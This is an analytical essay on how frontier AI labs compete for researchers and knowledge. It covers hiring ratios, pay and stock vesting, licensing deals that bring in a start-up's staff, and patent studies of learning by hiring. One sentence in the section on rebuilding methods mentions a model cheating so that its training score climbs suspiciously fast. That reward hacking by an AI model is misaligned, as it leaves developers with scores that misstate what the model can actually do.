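In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI researchers said the model was general-purpose and worked for hours in plain text, without mathematical software, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*. They also mentioned advances in reinforcement learning and heavy use of computing power as the model answered. Rivals learned that they might not need a specialised system such as DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with formal mathematical tools. But OpenAI did not disclose the model's design, its training data or the cost per problem.

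OpenAI gave a similar hint in May 2026, when one of its unreleased models disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. OpenAI said this too was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no added software to search through proof strategies. A rival that believes this can skip building such software.

The largest example came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI included summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. It also supplied Lean versions of about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical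 proofs* (2026). Lean is a language that lets a computer check a proof.

OpenAI did not release the prompts behind its AI-written math papers or name the model that wrote them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, and to avoid turning them into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI did give estimates of the computing power.

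A competitor could use those estimates to decide whether it could afford a similar project. OpenAI said that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. If the model spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, the 4,000 problems took about 12,000 hours in total, or 32 hours for each of the 372 families of results. Dividing 372 by 4,000 wouldn't give a success rate, though, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and one family may cover several problems.

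Rivals can also study the manuscripts and probably train on them, since OpenAI released them under an open-source licence. The Lean proofs would be the most valuable for training because a computer has already checked their logic. But 722 papers are a tiny amount of training data, and a finished proof leaves out most of the false starts that led to it.

An announcement that a model can do something is useful to competitors only if it is true. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A competitor can learn that a model can do research mathematics even if some of the results are wrong, but it would need to know how many hold up before trying to match OpenAI's pace or cost.

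### Who the announcements are for

OpenAI said it released the manuscripts to help mathematics advance. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests other possible motives. One is to draw attention away from an earlier result, after two mathematicians accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. Another is to persuade investors that the company is close to AI that can outdo people at almost any mental task. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public and reportedly hopes for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion.

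Researchers see the same announcements as investors and customers, and those choosing between labs may well prefer the one that seems to have the best unreleased model, since they would get to work with it. But that doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to attract recruits. Sutskever's 2016 email was about sharing the science, which OpenAI didn't do here.

Anthropic has been more explicit about recruiting. When it announced major interpretability papers in May 2024 and March 2025, it ended both summaries with an invitation to apply for jobs on the team. This is direct evidence that a lab uses research announcements to recruit, but Anthropic had published the methods in both cases. The evidence that labs recruit by showing a result and hiding the method is weaker, and rests mostly on the plausible assumption that such results make a lab more attractive to applicants.

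A lab can also give its researchers public credit without publishing the method. OpenAI released a list of o1's contributors, and one of its researchers, Alexander Wei, announced the Olympiad result on his own social media account. This gives researchers some of the recognition that a paper would, but it also helps competitors identify people to recruit. In 2025 Meta hired several people from the o1 list, including Trapit Bansal and Shengjia Zhao.

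## How researchers move between the labs, and what they are paid

The researchers Meta hired from the o1 list were a small part of the movement between frontier labs. Zeki Data's August 2026 study, the most recent measure of that movement, compares how many researchers and engineers each company hires with how many it loses.

### Arrivals and departures

The 20,900 people Zeki counted are research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title that OpenAI and Anthropic give to most of their technical employees. Zeki left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, according to Nolan. The study may miss some of the best-known moves, because many star researchers have executive titles. Shazeer, for example, was a vice-president at Google.

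Zeki divided each company's arrivals by its departures:

| Company | Arrivals per departure | Period | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not reported |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |

DeepMind is still gaining staff, but its ratio has fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Its latest figure covers a single quarter, which had not ended when Zeki compiled the data in August. The other companies' figures cover a full year, so they are only loosely comparable with DeepMind's.

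It is tempting to read the ratio as a measure of how well a company keeps its people. But a company that is growing fast hires many people whether or not anyone leaves. Suppose a lab starts the year with N people, hires H and loses X. Its growth rate is g = (H − X)/N and its exit rate is x = X/N, which gives

H/X = 1 + g/x

A lab that loses 10% of its staff in a year scores 2 if it grows by 10%, and 16 if it grows by 150%.

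The same formula gives a rough annual exit rate for each lab, which is the growth rate divided by the ratio minus one. OpenAI's is 97% divided by 4.7, or about 21%, and Anthropic's is 152% divided by 21, or about 7%. Anthropic therefore seems to keep its staff better, but its ratio of 22 also depends heavily on growth. If it had lost 7% of its staff and grown only as fast as DeepMind, its ratio would have been 4.7, below OpenAI's 5.7.

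These exit rates could be quite inaccurate, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios cover only 2025. The averages include years when both labs were small, and small companies can grow very fast. In 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. If OpenAI's technical staff grew by 60% in 2025 instead of 97%, its exit rate would be about 13%.

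Anthropic's average growth is probably closer to its recent growth. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that its whole workforce rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026. That is growth of about 169% a year. The formula gives DeepMind an exit rate of 27%, which is hard to believe. DeepMind's average growth includes the years when it hired 12 people for each one who left, and may include staff it gained when Google merged its two AI laboratories in 2023.

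In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, while DeepMind had kept 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%, according to Fortune. If all those people had joined exactly two years earlier, Anthropic would be losing 11% of them a year and OpenAI 18%. The true rates must be higher, since many had joined more recently. Anthropic and DeepMind kept almost the same share of their recruits, so at that time they differed much more in how fast they hired than in the share of recruits they lost.

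SignalFire also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic's growth also contributes to these ratios, because a company with hundreds of vacancies hires from many places.

Two of Zeki's other findings about DeepMind are less serious than they sound. Zeki reported a net loss in language models because specialists in language and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and only 15.6% of those who joined. But if DeepMind hires two people for each one who leaves, it loses 19 specialists in every 100 departures and gains 31 from the 200 arrivals. It would then have more specialists than before, although perhaps less experienced ones. Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people named on the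 AlphaFold 2 paper have left. The paper came out in 2021, so this is a loss of about 11% a year, which is normal for these companies.

In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Some of that fall was bound to happen once American labs opened offices in London and Zurich, but it still matters because DeepMind's rivals can now hire people who once had few other places to work.

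### The wider AI workforce

Li and colleagues studied a much larger group over a longer period. They counted how many people left an AI job at one company for an AI job at another in each year from 2010 to 2022, identifying these jobs by searching titles and descriptions for 213 terms related to AI. The 10% of companies that hired the most took 55.8% of these people in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. In other kinds of hiring, the top 10% had a larger share, about 83%, which hardly changed.

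Companies that had hired more AI workers in the past also tended to hire more later. In the United States, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another could expect about 2.06 times as many new ones. For other workers, the multiple was slightly below two.

Yet the leading companies kept changing. Li and colleagues scored each company highly if it attracted people from other high-scoring companies, and called the top tenth the core. In an average year, 72.6% of the companies in the American core for AI workers stayed in it, compared with 90.5% for other workers. At that rate, about a fifth of the original AI core would remain after five years if companies that dropped out never came back. DeepMind's decline since 2023 is consistent with this turnover.

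The study gives little direct evidence about frontier labs. It covers only publicly traded companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in it, and its data end just as ChatGPT appeared. It also counts anyone whose job involves AI, which is why JPMorgan Chase and Walmart are among the ten most central American companies for 2022.

### The main moves since 2021

Seven OpenAI staff, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. They knew OpenAI's methods well. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, had worked on its GPT-3 language model and its programming system Codex. He and Dario Amodei had also worked on scaling laws, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). These equations predict how much a model will improve as its size, data and computing power increase.

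For the next few years most of the famous departures were to start-ups. That changed in 2025, when Meta began recruiting from its rivals on a large scale. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed in April. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new superintelligence group. Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* treats this as the start of the current talent race. When Mark Zuckerberg introduced the group to Meta's staff at the end of June, he named 11 recruits, seven of them from OpenAI.

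Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, an automatically compiled list of about 50 reported moves, includes 26 from June and July 2025. The most common route was from OpenAI to Meta, with 14 moves. The list relies on news coverage, so it leaves out nearly everyone who isn't famous, but it gives an idea of how sudden the recruitment was.

Meta also tried to buy two start-ups led by former OpenAI executives, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. After failing, it hired Safe Superintelligence co-founder Daniel Gross in June 2025 and Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Andrew Tulloch by October, according to Verdict. Two more Thinking Machines Lab co-founders, chief technology officer Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. According to Keenable's list, by August Zoph had left for DeepMind and Metz for Meta. If so, each worked for three labs in about two years.

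Google had the most conspicuous departures of 2026. Jumper announced on 19 June that he was joining Anthropic, a day after Shazeer's move to OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, soon followed him. The next Monday Google's shares fell by as much as 7%. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, replied that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab (Semafor, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*). Semafor's reporter thought he had a point, since new graduates may well make the next discoveries.

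In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop. Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat went with him. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind on the same day, according to Tech Brew's *Google’s AI godfathers are logging off*. Google had lost all three of Gemini's technical leads, Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, in about two months. Newcomer also counts the move by Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had started an education company in 2024, among the year's important ones.

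In November, Cat Wu, who ran Anthropic's programming product Claude Code, left for OpenAI, according to dawn.fi's *Claude Codesta vastannut pomo loikkasi OpenAI:lle* (2026). The same month, Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, joined Anthropic after about eight months in the job, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 核心高管再出走，首席战略官跳槽 Anthropic*. Neither was running the training of a frontier model, so they probably know more about their former employers' products and plans than about the details of training. Zeki's study would have excluded both as managers or executives.

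### What the labs offer

Pay for the best-known researchers rose steadily for years and then jumped. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports pay of up to $500,000 in 2017. By about 2023, leading software engineers were paid more than $700,000. In the summer of 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, or more than $60 million a year.

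These large figures are usually totals for several years, and much of the money is stock that the recruit gets only by staying. They also often come from people with a reason to exaggerate, such as a competitor who has just lost someone or a candidate who is still negotiating. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had discussed a package with Tulloch worth up to $1.5 billion if Meta's shares did extremely well, but Meta disputed the account.

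A huge offer can make sense for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres. Suppose a lab spends $50 billion a year on computing and pays a researcher $25 million. The researcher only has to make that computing 0.05% more useful to cover the cost. This assumes that nobody already at the lab would have found the same improvement, and that rivals don't learn it so quickly that it brings no advantage. A lab may also hire someone to keep them away from a competitor, which can be worthwhile even if their work earns the lab less than their pay.

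Current and former employees told Nolan that Meta and Microsoft have also tempted DeepMind's staff with large amounts of cash. For most researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, though, stock is probably the largest part of their pay.

### Stock that keeps people, and stock that lets them go

Labs usually give stock in stages so that employees have a reason to stay. On a common schedule, a quarter of the grant vests, or becomes the employee's to use, after one year, and the rest vests monthly over the next three years, so someone who leaves after 11 months gets none of it. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received options on this schedule in 2024 to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

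OpenAI has sped up stock vesting for new employees. It has also given more stock than its competitors and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Faster vesting helps OpenAI recruit, because candidates who give up stock elsewhere can replace it sooner. If a stock grant vests monthly from the start over four years, an employee who leaves after 11 months keeps about 23% of it. Faster vesting also makes it easier for other labs to hire OpenAI's employees away, so OpenAI may have to spend more on retention bonuses.

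Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 before a planned stock market listing, shows how much money employees can lose by leaving. On 30 June, its outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise, IBTimes UK reported. Options accounting for $50.1 billion of that had already vested. The other $48.1 billion comes to about $9 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there in September, though early employees hold far more than that and recent recruits far less. A rival may have to offer an early employee tens of millions of dollars just to match what they would give up.

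Most of this value comes from the rise in Anthropic's share price. The average option lets its holder buy a share for $2.89, and the prospectus assumes a listing price of $74, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At that price, 100,000 average options would earn their holder about $7.1 million before tax. Anthropic's success may therefore explain much of its low exit rate, since people who leave give up more when the shares have risen. We can't tell how many would have stayed anyway because they like the work or share the company's aims.

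DeepMind staff told Nolan that the chance to own shares before a listing also attracts people from Google. Anthropic's shares were worth $17.66 at the end of 2025. If Anthropic lists at $74 a share, $1 million of stock granted then would be worth about $4.2 million. Google is already public and enormous, so its shares are much less likely to quadruple in a year. Once Anthropic lists, though, it will have to give new recruits stock at the market price and will lose some of this advantage.

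Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. For most of these, employees receive the shares only after they have both worked four years and seen the company go public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

Labs can let staff sell some of their shares before the company lists. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for investors and employees to sell about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion. This allowed people to buy a house without changing jobs, but anyone who sold got only about a third of the assumed listing price.

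After the listing, staff will have to sell in stages. Eligible people can sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further dates well into 2027. The restrictions cover former employees as well as current ones, so staying doesn't let anyone sell sooner, and only unvested stock gives people a financial reason to remain.

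People who leave a company normally keep the shares they already own, and a new employer can pay them for the rest. This makes it less strange that Wu left just before a listing that could make many employees rich, a choice the report on dawn.fi described as odd. The listing may even make it easier for others to leave, because people with a few million dollars are freer to take risks.

Founders can earn more than the best-paid recruits. Each of Anthropic's seven founders plans to sell $250 million of shares in the listing, about as much as Deitke's whole reported package, and will still own many more. New founders can also raise money quickly. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence and raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

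### Hiring a start-up's team

A large company can also hire a start-up's main people and license its technology without buying the start-up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and reportedly agreed to pay the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, which makes programming tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers.

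The licence lets the new employees keep using what they built at the start-up. If Google had only hired them, the start-up could have sued it for using trade secrets. Part of the money goes to the start-up's investors, who might otherwise be left with only a company that had lost its best people. The buyer can also move faster than in an ordinary takeover, but competition authorities may still review the deal. Britain's regulator decided it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, then cleared it.

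When a company licenses another company's technology and hires its staff, it keeps the right to use the technology even if those people later leave. In August 2024, Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and to bring back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had left Google in 2021. Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years after his return.

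## What a researcher brings to a new employer

Shazeer could bring OpenAI what he remembered about training Gemini, but not Google's code, data or chips. What a rival gains from such a move depends on how much of that work it can repeat with its own code, data and chips.

### From memory to a working model

A researcher who spent two years training one lab's reasoning models and then joined another lab would remember the outline of the method and which ideas her old team dropped, but not the hundreds of exact settings. She would also have learned to recognize warning signs, such as a score that climbs suspiciously fast because the model has found a way to cheat.

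A researcher's new colleagues need enough background to use what she tells them. If she says "we tried that and it didn't work", a team that already trains reasoning models can act on it the same day, but a team that has never trained one may not know what to do with it. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, describe it as a paradox that companies look outside for knowledge when they have fallen behind, even though those with some experience of a technology are better placed to acquire it.

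A researcher who changes labs can't show her new colleagues her old lab's results, so they may want to repeat an experiment before they rely on what she tells them. The new employer still saves money, because it pays to test one promising idea instead of twenty.

The new lab has to redo much of the work. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of problems with automatic checkers, software that runs the model on many chips at once, and tests that show whether the model is improving. The recruit knows what a good version of each looks like, but somebody still has to build it. Different hardware adds to the work. Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself, while many of its rivals rely on Nvidia's, so much of what a researcher leaving DeepMind knows about making training run fast may no longer apply.

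Some of what a researcher knows is useless without the old lab's models, users or budget. The best learning rate (how far training adjusts the model at each step) for one model can ruin another with a different design. A good way to filter users' conversations doesn't help a company with few users, and a start-up can't use a technique that helps only in training runs that are too expensive for it.

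The chip industry offers a parallel. Almeida's thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, found that knowledge of chip design spread among companies in the same area but knowledge of fabrication did not. A plausible reason is that an engineer can design chips anywhere with the right software, while much of fabrication is getting one particular factory to work.

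### Engineers and their patents

Most evidence on learning by hiring (a firm gaining technical knowledge by recruiting people from other firms) comes from patents. A patent names the inventor and usually the employer, so if a later patent lists a new employer, the inventor has moved. Each patent also cites earlier ones, and these citations suggest where its ideas came from.

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, traced citations of important semiconductor patents and the moves of patent holders between companies. Knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and engineers in those regions often changed employers without leaving the area. This fits the idea that engineers carried the knowledge with them. But the study compares regions, and Silicon Valley differs from other places in more ways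 than how often engineers change jobs.

Those changes were frequent. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) quotes the regional scholar AnnaLee Saxenian's report that electronics firms there had average staff turnover of more than 35% a year in the 1970s. Even OpenAI's estimated exit rate of about 21% in 2025 is well below that.

Song and colleagues looked for engineers who had patented for an American semiconductor company and later for a Korean or Taiwanese one. They found 78 probable matches and kept 28 after checking their records. These engineers filed 72 patents before they moved and 82 afterwards, and the later patents built on the work of their former American employers. Korea's yearly total of semiconductor patents in the United States rose from none in 1983 to 386 in 1997, more than twice Germany's. The 28 engineers can't have produced that rise by themselves, but Song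 and colleagues concluded from interviews that such recruits played a significant role in it.

Their companion paper, *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003), studied engineers who moved from American to foreign companies. It found that knowledge was more likely to transfer when the hiring company depended less on its own past research, when the recruit's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when the recruit worked outside the company's core technology.

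If AI is similar, two leading labs that train similar models in similar ways have little to learn from an average hire, and a lab entering a new area has the most to learn. This is compatible with the finding that companies need some experience before they can absorb outside knowledge, because a company can be generally competent and still lack the recruit's speciality. For example, a lab might train good language models but have never trained a reasoning model.

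Singh and Agrawal measured how much more a company uses a person's earlier ideas after hiring that person. They took 3,976 patents from the 1980s, each by a single inventor who later changed companies, and paired each with a patent from the same year and field whose inventor had not moved. Then they counted how often the hiring company cited each patent.

Before the move, the company cited the future recruit's patent 0.0140 times a year and the matching patent 0.0051 times. After the move the figures were 0.0396 and 0.0061. They are tiny because any one company ignores most patents. The effect of the hire is the first rise minus the second:

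(0.0396 − 0.0140) − (0.0061 − 0.0051) = 0.0246

Subtracting the second rise allows for the chance that the company was turning towards that technology anyway. After further adjustments, the increase was 0.0283, or 202% of the rate before the move, so the company used the recruit's old ideas about three times as much as before. Comparing the two groups of patents only after the move would have put the increase at 484%, which is misleading because companies tend to recruit people whose work they already use.

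To find out who used the ideas, Singh and Agrawal analyzed a smaller set of 2,543 patents that they had matched more strictly. The table breaks down the total effect in this set, which was 0.0296.

| Who made the extra citations | Extra citations per patent per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit, alone or in a team | 0.0135 | 46% |
| People who had patented with the recruit | 0.0066 | 22% |
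| Everyone else at the company | 0.0095 | 32% |

Colleagues were slow to pick up the recruit's ideas and carry on without help. For at least eight years, more than a third of the company's citations to the recruit's earlier patents came from the recruit.

A company that depends on one person for an idea is in a weak position when that person asks for a raise, and Singh and Agrawal suggest that the recruit may capture much of the gain. This could help explain the pay packages at AI labs. The new employer's dependence on the recruit matters less to the lab that lost the researcher, because a frontier lab puts most of its effort into a few models, and a recruit who improves the main one helps the whole company even if nobody else there fully understands the improvement.

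Singh and Agrawal prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas rather than causes it, because a company may hire someone just as it starts using their work for other reasons. Their sample also leaves out people who never patented again after moving, some of whom probably became managers and taught others what they knew.

### What patent citations miss

Hiring the recruits tripled the use of their patents, even though anyone could have read those patents without hiring them. Reading a patent was evidently a poor substitute for employing its inventor. A hire should matter more for an unpublished training method, because rivals have no description to read.

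Patent citations can't confirm this, because a lab that wants to keep a method secret won't patent it. They also miss negative results, since a team that drops a bad idea on a colleague's advice has nothing to cite. And they can overstate what a recruit does alone. American law requires applicants to list relevant earlier inventions they know about, and inventors know their own best, so some of the recruit's 46% may reflect this legal duty.

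AI also changes faster. Singh and Agrawal followed each patent for 12 years, but a frontier model can be out of date within a year. If a recruit's knowledge spreads slowly through a company, the recruit may leave, or the knowledge may no longer be new, before most colleagues learn it.

Another problem is that a few companies own most patents, as *The Effect of Learning by Hiring on Productivity* points out. The paper recommends looking at productivity instead, since a company can use new knowledge without patenting anything.

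### AI workers and company sales

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, take this approach. They asked whether companies sell more when they hire AI workers from employers that have many of them. They used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and studied 3,502 listed American companies, of which 2,189 had hired AI workers from other firms. For each company they calculated an "AI pool":

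AI pool = sum over all sources i of pᵢ × (AI workers at i / all workers at i)

Here pᵢ is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from source i. If a retailer hires eight AI workers from a bank where 1% of the staff work on AI, and two from a software firm where 5% do, its pool is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

Wang and colleagues then compared sales across companies, allowing for differences in industry, materials, capital and staff. The effect of the pool was about 0.5%. The calculation uses logarithms of both sales and the pool, so a company with twice the pool sells about 0.35% more. Earlier studies of ordinary information technology found an effect of 2% to 3%, but IT workers made up about 2% of the workforce and AI workers make up only 0.2%. Adjusting for this difference, they conclude that the AI effect is two to three times as large. Their rounded figures give 1.7 to 2.5 times,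 and the adjustment assumes that ten times as many AI workers would bring ten times the benefit.

The type of company people came from also seemed to matter. When they added a measure of how much the source companies experimented, or of how flat their hierarchies were, the AI pool no longer had a clear effect. They infer that people from flat, experimental companies bring more useful knowledge.

The flatness measure is doubtful, however. It divides the number of employees by the number of management levels, which is capped at 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 100 employees and five levels scores 20. The measure may therefore mostly identify big employers. If so, the lesson would be to hire from companies like Google, whatever their hierarchies look like.

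Li and colleagues found that when a company moved one standard deviation closer to the centre of the AI hiring network, its enterprise value (roughly, the value of its shares plus its debt, minus its cash) was about 2.3% higher the next year, even after they allowed for the size of its AI workforce. Recruits may have brought useful knowledge, or the same promising companies may have attracted both researchers and investors.

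Wang's study, like Li's, covers only listed companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic could appear only as former employers. A retailer's sales are also weak evidence of whether a lab trained a better model.

### What people in the field say

People inside the labs say knowledge spreads much faster than the patent studies suggest. Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google, wrote in a memo leaked in May 2023 that the company's researchers regularly left for other firms, so "we can assume they know everything we know". He wanted Google to work more closely with developers who share their models openly, which is easier to justify if secrets get out anyway.

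In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that spring, wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets and that people talked at parties in San Francisco. He was calling for much stricter security and starting an investment firm based on his view that AI would soon become extremely powerful.

A month later Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer that keeping methods closed gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. DeepSeek gives its models away, so he was also defending its strategy.

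Aschenbrenner, Sernau and Liang each had a reason to say that secrets don't last, but Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to guard their methods, while Sernau and Liang thought openness made more sense. Their agreement that methods leak is therefore more convincing than the same claim from any one of them. But none of them measured how long a method takes to spread, and knowing about a method is different from being able to use it well. Liang said that DeepSeek's real protection was its team and the know-how it had built up.

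### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's founders are the best example of a group taking its knowledge to a new company. By December 2021, about a year after they left OpenAI, Anthropic had described experiments on a language model with 52 billion parameters. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and released Claude to the public in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it used.

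Anthropic's founders needed about a year to train a large model and three to overtake the best one that OpenAI had released by early 2023. Both the knowledge they brought with them and the money they raised helped. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, and in September 2023 Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion.

Other companies trained large models at the time without a team from OpenAI. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released one with 178 billion parameters in August 2021, slightly larger than GPT-3. OpenAI had published enough about GPT-3 for a competent team to build something of the same size. Experience probably mattered more for later models, since AI21 didn't keep up with the frontier and Anthropic did. But Anthropic also had much more money by then, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from what its founders knew.

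xAI moved faster at first. Elon Musk introduced the company in July 2023 with 11 researchers who had worked at places such as DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. In November it announced Grok-1, which it said had taken four months to develop. The model scored 73% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4. A new team had matched OpenAI's previous generation within months.

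That year Meta had also released its Llama models and described much of how it trained them, so newcomers had less to rediscover than Anthropic did in 2021. xAI reached the frontier only in February 2025, with Grok 3. By then it had raised $12 billion in a single year and built a data centre in Memphis with at least 100,000 Nvidia chips. The researchers it hired could get it started quickly, but it needed the chips to catch up.

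### Meta before and after its recruits

Meta already had chips and a large research staff when it recruited researchers from its rivals in the summer of 2025, so its case is a better test of what new people add. Meta's new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg introduced the recruits.

Meta nearly caught up with the leading AI models in a year. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Meta's Muse Spark 52 points on its Intelligence Index. On the same edition, the leading models had 57 points and Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick had 18.

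Some of that rise would have happened without the recruits. Muse Spark, unlike Llama 4 Maverick, is a reasoning model, and reasoning models do much better on tests of this kind. Meta could have learned the basic method from DeepSeek's R1 paper. The recruits from OpenAI's o1 team may have helped it avoid mistakes, as Song and colleagues' work would predict for a capable company in an unfamiliar area.

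Meta's capital spending also rose, from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year. Much of this paid for data centres that weren't ready in time for Muse Spark, but a lab that expects more chips can use its existing ones more freely.

Meta's own account gives some reason to think that its progress didn't come from spending alone. The company said it had rebuilt its training methods over nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Buying more chips doesn't directly reduce how much computing power a model needs, although it does allow more experiments. Meta based the estimate on small models, and after such an expensive hiring campaign it had a strong incentive to present the results favorably. Even if the estimate is right, the improvement could have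 come from the recruits, from other labs' papers or from people who were already at Meta.

Meta also changed the organisation that its new hires joined, cutting about 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025. Wang and colleagues take the cuts as a sign that having top talent doesn't guarantee that a company can use it. The cuts also make it harder to separate the effect of the newcomers from that of a reorganisation.

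### Famous founders without a frontier model

Experienced people are not enough to make a start-up succeed, as the companies founded by people who left OpenAI and DeepMind in 2023 and 2024 show. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, largely because of the people it had brought from OpenAI. Verdict reported that by January 2026 it had released one product, Tinker, which helps customers adapt existing language models. H Company, which former DeepMind employees started in France, raised $220 million and then lost three of its five co-founders over what they called "operational differences".

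Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, was valued at $32 billion by April 2025 and had no product. This is weaker evidence, because the company had said from the start that it would not sell anything until it had built a safe superintelligence. Nobody outside the company knows how good its models are.

Money could explain much of this. Thinking Machines Lab had a sixth of what xAI raised in 2024 alone, though its founders must still have known how to train a model after leaving OpenAI. A team that knows how to use 100,000 chips but can rent only a few thousand has to choose a smaller project, and a tool for adapting other people's models is a sensible one.

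Microsoft had money and had hired staff from Inflection AI, but that group took 17 months to produce its first large model, MAI-1-preview. The model entered a popular user ranking in 13th place in August 2025. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had limited what it could build on its own, so the result isn't a fair test of the people it hired.

DeepSeek shows that a lab can get close to the frontier without hiring from the companies ahead of it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his staff were mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities and that nobody who worked on DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from abroad. He had reason to praise such graduates because he was recruiting them. The company could still learn from its rivals' papers and announcements, and perhaps from their models' outputs.

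Executives who are losing staff naturally stress what an individual can't take to a new employer. When Meta was making offers to Anthropic's researchers in 2025, Dario Amodei said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to Anthropic's mission, and he needed his own employees to believe this.

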